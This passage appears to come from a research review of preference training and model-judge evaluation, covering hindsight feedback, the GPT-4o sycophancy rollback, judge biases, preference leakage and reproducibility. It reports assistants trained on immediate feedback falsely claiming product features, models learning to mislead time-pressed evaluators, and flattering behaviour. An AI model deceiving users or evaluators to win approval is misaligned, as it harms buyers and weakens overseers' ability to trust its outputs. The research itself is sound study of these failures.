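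| PPO, feedback with hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the assistant was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied. But their average utility was −0.71, which means at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement, since no other outcome scores below zero. In one example, this assistant claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it.

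Hindsight made the advice more honest, though utility was only 0.18. The last row is encouraging for anyone without a large model, because even the assistant's own model simulated outcomes well enough to keep utility positive.

As with the manipulative assistants in the earlier study, general tests showed little of the harm. Immediate-feedback training had badly affected advice in the shop, but on TrustLLM, a collection of tests for trustworthiness, it lowered Llama-3-8B's average hallucination score only from 0.44 to 0.43 (higher is better). Hindsight training raised the score to 0.50.

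#### How far ahead must the rater see?

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that remains when the rater sees only $N$ steps into the future. If each step's reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ at every step, the estimated difference between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

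With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from about 3.1 after 10 steps to less than 0.05 after 50. Simulating far enough ahead therefore solves the problem in theory, provided the simulation is accurate.

A buyer can check a television's resolution as soon as the box is open, but the harm from a relapse may take months to appear, and the first consequence may be pleasant. In the action-advice setting, for example, simulated users reported back after acting on the advice, and their good experiences made the harmful advice look better. Hindsight would help there only if the simulation reached the bad consequences. It would probably fix false booking claims, but it offers little for political flattery, which may have no visible outcome to rate.

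#### The same advice with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping assistants with 200 people recruited online. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on simulated feedback, one with hindsight and one without. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service immediately and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

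| Measure | Immediate feedback | Feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought, so the deceptive assistant fooled ordinary participants, not just an unusually gullible minority.

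In their first ratings, people also differed from the simulated customers, whose feedback rewarded deception during training. A gap of 0.05 points is well within chance, so people gave the deceptive assistant no clear advantage. Their ratings would have failed to punish deception, but this study gives no evidence that they would have rewarded it. Real ratings might therefore push a model towards deception more slowly than the simulation suggests, or not at all in this task.

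The experiment was also quite restricted. Participants chose questions from a short menu, and the assistants gave prewritten replies. Participants had no other source of information and were shopping to meet someone else's requirement, with no money at stake. A real customer might look up the specifications before spending \$1,500.

### Evidence from real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people with limited time to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. Preference training made the answers more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

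Williams and colleagues think the findings of Wen and colleagues make their own results more credible. They call those findings a conservative guide to what would happen with users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer and so can't target that person's weaknesses. The argument is sensible but incomplete, because users know more about their own needs than an annotator does and may catch errors that an annotator under time pressure would miss. Wen and colleagues also measured mistakes about correctness, which are different from encouraging an addiction.

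The clearest case from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

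Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve the release measured sycophancy specifically.

This episode answers one doubt about the simulations, since a large company did train on users' ratings and believed the ratings had contributed to the problem. Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The flattery was also general, and OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable users and treat them differently, which is the most worrying result in the simulated study.

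The best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm, including one man's suicide, involved some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. Williams and colleagues mention these cases and suggest that the training could have played a part. But companion apps may attract more vulnerable people than other chatbots do, and their designers may want a warm, agreeable character from the start, so the same cases could have occurred without training on user feedback.

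To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare two copies of the same assistant, only one of them trained on real users' ratings. Nobody could ethically run this experiment on people in crisis, but researchers could run it in a shop like the one Liang and colleagues built, where participants lose nothing if they buy the wrong television.

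## What goes wrong when language models judge other language models?

In most of the manipulation experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model that rated the assistant's answers had started as a copy of the assistant. Researchers and developers also use model judges to rank finished models, select preference data and guide other development decisions, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Judges Matters*. These judges respond to surface features such as the order of the answers, may favour their own answers or those of related models, and share mistakes that adding more judges does not remove.

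### Order, length and style

When a language model compares two answers, their order can decide which one it picks. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked three models to choose between news summaries, then swapped their order and asked again. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in four newer families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Their judges reversed themselves on 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. Random inconsistency can't explain rates this high. If a judge picks answer A with probability $q$ each time, whatever the order, the chance that its two verdicts differ is

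$$2q(1-q) \le 0.5$$

The judges must therefore have been responding to the order of the answers, and they picked the first one 77.8% of the time. Awuni and colleagues tested compressed versions of models from 2024, so current judges may do better.

The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if its choice changes. This cancels a pure preference for first place, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. For Gemma, it leaves only about a fifth of the pairs to decide the result.

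A preference for length is less clearly a fault, because people tend to prefer long answers too, as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers did. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Amazon Web Services that was developing a model-judging product, compared nine model judges with trained human raters. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once the analysis included the human scores. Replacing the judges with people would not have removed the preference for length on those prompts.

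### Does a judge recognise its own writing?

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries, and had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also summarise the articles. Each model then saw two summaries of an article, one of them its own. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written.

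All three models tended to choose their own summaries as better. Some of these choices had to be wrong, because when two models compared their summaries, the rates at which each chose its own added up to more than 100%. For example, if GPT-4 chose its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose its own 60% of the time, both would have chosen their own summaries for at least 30% of the articles.

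GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the same linear relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels. The researchers also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred the summary labelled as their own, but the swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail.

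Panickssery and colleagues describe this as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference. They had no independent measure of which summaries were better, so they could not say how much of the preference was unfair.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated fair from unfair self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. When only one answer was correct, the researchers could check whether the judge had picked it.

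Models that were better at solving the problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a maths problem, that solution was right 96.6% of the time. But the model also preferred its own solution in 86% of the cases where that solution was the wrong one.

These two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose it judges 200 pairs, and its own answer is correct in 192. If it prefers its own answer in 187 of those 192 and in 7 of the other 8, it is right in 187 of the 194 cases where it prefers itself, or 96%. It also prefers its own answer in 88% of the cases where that answer is wrong. Those 7 errors would barely change an average over all questions, but they matter more for preference labels because a model most needs correcting on the questions it gets wrong.

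#### A control for difficult questions

A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and measured the probability that it chose its own. Then they replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

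| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |

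Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged their own poor summaries more harshly than other models' poor summaries. However, the labels for which summaries were poor came from GPT-5, which is in the same family as both judges, so a repeat with human labels would be more convincing.

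The bias that remains is largest in some of the most capable judges, which researchers are most likely to use. Some of these estimates rest on few cases. For example, Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the maths problems wrong. The control may also remove too much. If the replacement answer comes from a related model, any bias towards related models raises both probabilities and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

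Simple remedies have a mixed record. Chen and colleagues found that judges were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this once they applied their control, and in Qwen models the bias seemed to grow. Hiding which model wrote each answer also does little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%. The study compares different judges on the same answer, so it can't rule out that a judge with a mistaken medical belief would accept the same mistake from any model.

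### Favour towards relatives

Keeping a model from judging its own answers doesn't solve the problem if it also favours its relatives. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three human raters scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the nine models scored them too. In simplified form, the analysis assumes that

$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{relative}}$$

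- $\delta$ is how generous the judge is in general.
- $\beta$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones.
- $\gamma$ is the bonus for an answer the judge wrote itself ($\mathbf{1}_{\text{own}}$ is 1 for such answers and 0 for others).
- $\lambda$ is the bonus for an answer by another model in its family.

In an example from the paper, $\beta$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other.

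GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers when judging, while Llama 3 8B penalised its own, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was small, about 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, so a difference of that size could change which of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

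Human ratings are an imperfect control. Raters often disagreed on the finer distinctions, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that noise in the ratings can inflate the estimated bias. If a judge's answers are better in a way the raters missed, the formula counts the difference as favouritism.

#### Separating favour from quality

Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from the same families to 194 prompts. Each family supplied two models of different sizes, and no judge saw its own answers. The four judges each compared all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

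The obvious calculation is misleading. It compares how often the Qwen judge chose Qwen's answers with how often it chose everyone else's, and Qwen had the strongest answers. Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of comparisons that judge $j$ awards to candidate $c$, with a reversal counting as half a win. It splits into

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is this judge's particular favour towards it. Comparing candidates under one judge mixes the two terms. Comparing judges on one candidate keeps $b_c$ fixed, so only differences in $\gamma$ remain. By the first method, Qwen had a bias of 16.0 points and Yi, the weakest candidate, had −0.4. The second method gave very different results:

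| Candidate | Share from its own family's judge | Average share from the other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Indecision, rather than favour, could explain part of the difference for Gemma and Yi. A judge that reverses itself on most pairs gives every candidate close to 50%, which is more than a weak candidate would otherwise get. Indecision would lower a strong candidate's score, so it can't explain the result for Qwen.

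Judges probably favour text from their own model family because it is more familiar to them. They assigned it about twice the probability per token that they assigned to text from other families. Adding this measure to the analysis reduced the estimated favour by 61%, while adding human verdicts on the quality of the answers did not reduce it. Awuni and colleagues don't claim to have shown that familiarity is the cause, but it would explain how a judge can favour text that it doesn't recognise as coming from its own family.

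An average difference of 6.7 points is large in practice. It exceeded eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of one version of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, which ranks models by a model judge's verdicts.

### Preference leakage

A judge's preferences can also pass to an unrelated model through that model's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these "students" against one another. Because the students in each comparison shared a base model, their differences came from the training data.

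The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If teacher $i$ gives its student a win rate of $w_{ii}$ and the rival teacher $j$ gives the same student $w_{ij}$, the excess is

$$\frac{w_{ii} - m_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{w_{ii} + w_{ij}}{2}$$

and the score is the average of this excess for the two students. If each teacher awards its own student 60% of the comparisons, the rival awards that student 40%. The midpoint is 50% and the score is 20%.

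| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row do not rule out bias, because the measure detects only disagreement between the two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, they could both overrate the same student and still score zero. Every high score involves Gemini, which would also be consistent with Gemini's preferences differing from those of the other two.

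Li and colleagues varied how closely the teacher and judge were related for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, using Mistral students. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a model closely related to the teacher, and to 2.8% when it was an older, more distantly related one. When the teacher had been trained on the judge's answers, the score stayed around 20%. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage in proportion to the amount added, with no safe threshold.

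The type of training mattered even more for preference research. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on human-written answers and then used DPO with the teacher's preference labels, the score was only 5.2%. Training on a judge's labels seems to pass on much less of its taste than training on its full answers. AlpacaFarm's starting policy, by contrast, learned from answers written by an OpenAI model, and OpenAI models then judged the results.

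Recognition doesn't seem to explain this bias, because the judges could not reliably identify their own students. A small classifier could tell the three kinds of student apart 82.4% of the time, so their writing did differ. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular features. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after removing style, 9.8% after removing format and 11.2% after changing the wording. Much of the bias towards related models may therefore be a preference for surface features that those models share.

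Leakage may be limited when a judge has firmer evidence than style. It was lowest for mathematical questions and higher for writing and programming. Public leaderboards provide little evidence of leakage. Three Vicuna models, which had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with a GPT-4 judge than with human voters, but this difference could easily have other causes.

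### Mistakes that a judge can't see

A judge that doesn't favour any model can still share errors with the model it judges, even when the two are unrelated. It will then accept answers that contain those errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in errors.

Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance. On multiple-choice questions, their measure, called CAPA, is

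$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{k-1}$$

when every question has $k$ options. Here $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The last factor is the chance that two independent wrong choices coincide.

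If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always give full probability to one option, their expected agreement is $0.64 + 0.04/3 \approx 0.65$.

| The models' errors | Observed agreement | $\kappa_p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same questions, different wrong options | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Overlap only as often as chance predicts | 0.65 | 0 |
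| Never on the same question | 0.60 | −0.15 |

Goel and colleagues computed this similarity for nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult exam questions. The models also answered the questions in their own words, and the judges marked these answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

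Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that this doesn't establish causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it. If the trend continues, independent judges for strong models will become harder to find.

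Similarity between two models may also limit what one can learn from the other's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 tasks, and the larger models improved more when the two models had made different mistakes before training. The labels were for questions with correct answers, so the result may not hold for preferences.

#### Three judges, or nine

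A panel seems the natural defence against one judge's mistakes. Suppose that three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4\%$$

Suppose a panel of three judges decides by majority vote, and each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing. Real panels fall in between. For example, if the judges share a single verdict in 39% of cases and decide independently in the rest, the majority is wrong in $0.39 \times 20\% + 0.61 \times 10.4\% \approx 14\%$ of cases.

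The figure of 39% is realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts a panel of $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho = 0.39$ are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise this number above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6, unless the new ones make different errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

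Unanimous agreement among judge models is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. An experimenter who treats their votes as ten independent observations will report margins of error that are too narrow.

*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts, but their errors were so correlated that they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt, though much of the problem remained. The panel still outperformed each of its members, which is an argument for using panels.

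### One base model in every role

These faults can combine when the starting policy, the simulated user and the judge all come from one base model. The policy writes text that is familiar to the judge, the simulated user words its requests in ways the policy can easily follow, and none of the three detects the errors they share. Experiments support parts of this account, but they have mostly tested the roles separately.

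A judge's bias towards related models probably does least harm when researchers compare two training methods from the same starting model, because the bias cancels if it raises both finished models' scores equally. It does distort comparisons with a model from another family. Mistakes that the judge shares with the models it rates are more dangerous because they may not cancel. If PPO exploits an error that the judge can't detect and DPO doesn't, PPO will appear to be the better method. Similarly, simulated customers' lenient ratings matter most when one method benefits more from leniency than another.

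Models that share a starting point may also be connected in a less visible way. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass between such models through data unrelated to the trait, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. In one example, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, the researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes picked up the obsession.

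The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, and the researchers also found it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so this explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

Transmission of this kind is only an inference for preference experiments. Cloud and colleagues trained the student on text that the teacher had written. In PPO or DPO with a simulated annotator, the policy usually learns from its own answers, and the annotator contributes only a score or a choice, which carries far less information than text does. The low leakage score for DPO suggests that labels transmit some of a judge's tastes, but the student and the judge in that experiment came from different families. The risk is clearer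 when researchers fine-tune the starting policy on answers written by the future judge or a copy of it. Researchers could test for transmission through labels directly by training two policies on the same kind of preference labels, one with labels from an annotator that shares their base model and the other with labels from an annotator that doesn't, and then checking both policies for traits unrelated to the task.

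### The case for model judges

Researchers have good reasons to keep using model judges. They are cheap enough to evaluate every version of a model during training, whereas a human study might cover only the final one. They apply the same instructions from the first answer to the last. They can also agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, as AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators did.

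That last argument depends on the task. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. On those pairs, the panel of model judges matched them only 57.1% of the time. Always giving the most common label would have matched them 42.1% of the time. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, stronger judges followed human ratings more closely, and judges did best on the qualities that people rated most consistently.

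A consistent bias is also easier to correct than an erratic one. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using a sample with human ratings to estimate how much a judge overrates itself and related models, then subtracting that amount from later scores. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled pairs that included an answer from one of GPT-4's student models. A correction based on separate examples reduced the imbalance in GPT-4's errors from 17.8 to 7.3 points, but telling the judge to avoid the bias did not help. Such corrections assume that nobody is trying to fool the judge, but people can write answers designed to score highly without being good.

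Human labellers share some of these faults, and they may miss errors in subjects they don't know. But a crowd of people judging separately is likely to be more varied than nine models that learned from much the same text. A model judge is therefore most reliable when the differences between systems are large and it could find the right answer itself. It is least reliable when there is only a small difference between a model related to the judge and an unrelated one, especially in open-ended writing, where the choice between many answers is a matter of taste.

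## Can another laboratory repeat the experiment?

Another laboratory can usually repeat part of such an experiment, but seldom all of it. Many of the models used as simulated users and judges run on a company's servers, and companies change or withdraw these models. Even when every model is still available, the same code can give different results on different days. And a result that repeats every time may hold only for the models in the original experiment.

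### Three meanings of "repeat"

Suppose a paper reports that DPO beats PPO, with GPT-4o as the annotator and a Llama model as the starting policy. Another laboratory could check this in three ways:

- An *exact rerun* uses the same code, data and models, and should give the same numbers. It catches mistakes in the original calculations.
- A *fresh run* keeps the design but collects new labels and trains again with new random numbers. The win rates will differ a little, but DPO should still come out ahead.
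- A *changed run* uses a different annotator, simulated user or starting policy. If DPO still wins, the finding is about the method and not just about GPT-4o and Llama.

Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download and keep. They help most with exact reruns, because the developer can't alter or withdraw the downloaded files. They help little with a changed run, in which researchers test what happens with a different model, as when Shao and colleagues tried random rewards on Llama as well as Qwen.

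A laboratory can reproduce a finding even when it cannot repeat the experiment exactly. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2020 experiment in which OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They started from open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used GPT-3.5 to judge the summaries. As in the original, larger models wrote better summaries. The replication was possible because OpenAI had published its human preference labels.

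### Withdrawn models

AlpacaFarm relied on hosted models that are no longer available. Dubois and colleagues gave exact version names for the OpenAI models in their ranking, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of retired models, lists a shutdown date for each.

| Model | Part in AlpacaFarm | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Opponent in every win rate, and the model behind four of the thirteen annotators | 4 January 2024 |
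| text-davinci-001 | One of the ranked systems | 4 January 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | The ranked system called ChatGPT | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | The ranked system called GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |

The loss of Davinci003 matters most for the annotators, because nobody can recreate the original pool without it. As an opponent, the model can easily be replaced by its stored answers to the 805 instructions. The stored labels also help, since a researcher can still train a reward model or run DPO on the 10,000 labelled pairs, but the original pool can't judge the new answers that the trained policy writes.

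More recent experiments will soon have the same problem. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate customers, and *CollabLLM* used GPT-4o mini to simulate users. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining versions of both models on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six.

Experiments that fine-tuned a hosted model are harder still to repeat. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one before, and it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. A laboratory that had never fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's service therefore can't run even a modified version of the experiment there.

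### The same name, a different model

A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* (2024) records in a November 2023 entry that the default version of "gpt-4" changed from 0314 to 0613. A researcher who requested "gpt-4" before and after that change would have used two different annotators in one experiment without changing the code.

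Researchers call such changes *drift*. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew early attention to them in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), which compares fixed versions of the model. *ChatLog* (2023) tracks ChatGPT more closely, recording its answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month and, for some, every day.

One objection to studies of drift is that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of ability. For example, if a new version started putting formatting marks around its code, and a test program rejected anything with such marks, the score would collapse even though the code still worked.

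This objection is important when testing whether a model has got worse, but much less so for a simulated annotator, whose behaviour has to stay the same. A version that starts to prefer shorter answers may be as capable as the old one, but it will label the pairs differently and could change which training method wins.

A quick way to check for drift is to have the annotator label the same 300 pairs at the start and end of a project. If it normally repeats 90% of its labels, chance would move that figure by only about two points, so a fall to 80% would be a clear sign that the annotator had changed.

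### Why identical requests get different answers

Dated version names don't solve everything, because even an unchanged model can answer the same request differently. Some of this is deliberate. A model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software draws a token at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*. At high temperatures the probabilities are more even, and as $T$ approaches zero they concentrate on the highest-scoring token. Researchers who want repeatable answers therefore set the temperature to zero, which should remove all randomness.

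A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on an open Qwen3 model at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

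A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. To save time, it divides long sums among the processor's cores differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of addition and slightly changes the results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens have almost equal scores, these small differences can change which one has the higher score. The model then generates the rest of its text from a different token.

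Thinking Machines points out that the routines that write text give exactly the same output whenever they receive exactly the same batch. Answers therefore vary because the batch size changes, not because cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. Routines that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size remove this variation. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

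The fix makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the fixed-order routines. A researcher can accept the slowdown on a private server but can't make a company that hosts the model adopt the fix. Even with the fix, answers may differ on other hardware or another software version.

The damage to preference labels is probably small. An annotator that writes just "A" or "B" will change its choice only when the two are almost tied. Simulated conversations are more fragile, because one different word in the user's first message can lead to a different reply, and every later turn builds on that reply.

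Rounding can affect training too. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers while another calculates the updates, and the two round differently. Thinking Machines trained a model on maths problems three times. When the researchers ignored the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. In the other two runs, they either corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs' results identical to the last bit, and the reward rose smoothly. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell how often a collapse would happen.

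### Details that papers leave out

Another group can follow a paper's correct description of preference training and still program many of the steps differently. Huang and colleagues list more than 20 such steps for PPO, and several look too small to mention.

Whether a model learns to stop writing can depend on how its training software handles *padding*, the tokens added to short texts to bring them to a common length. The software ignores padding when it calculates the loss. Programmers often use the end-of-text token as padding, so the software also ignores the real end of each text. The model then never learns to finish and often keeps writing. If the annotators favour long answers, researchers could easily mistake the result of this shortcut for an effect of the training method.

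Another laboratory would also need to know where to read the reward. The reward model produces a number at every token, but only the one at the end of the answer counts. In one example, that number was 0.65, compared with 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier.

*Dropout*, a common technique, switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares an answer's current probability with its probability when the policy generated it. Before the first update, the two should be equal. With dropout on, they differ even though the policy hasn't changed, so Huang and colleagues turn dropout off.

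Published descriptions can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the 2020 paper gave one formula for the random starting values of the reward model's last layer, while OpenAI's code used another. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the two differ by a factor of about 45. AlpacaFarm has a smaller discrepancy. Its results table gives a 1,000-character limit for answers from both ChatGPT and GPT-4, but its appendix gives 500 for GPT-4.

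Such limits matter. Dubois and colleagues report that ChatGPT's win rate was 89% without one, up from 61%, though with slightly different annotators.

### Random seeds

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines, among other things, the order of the training data and which tokens the model draws. Huang and colleagues trained every model with four seeds and also published the failed runs, which is more than most preference papers do.

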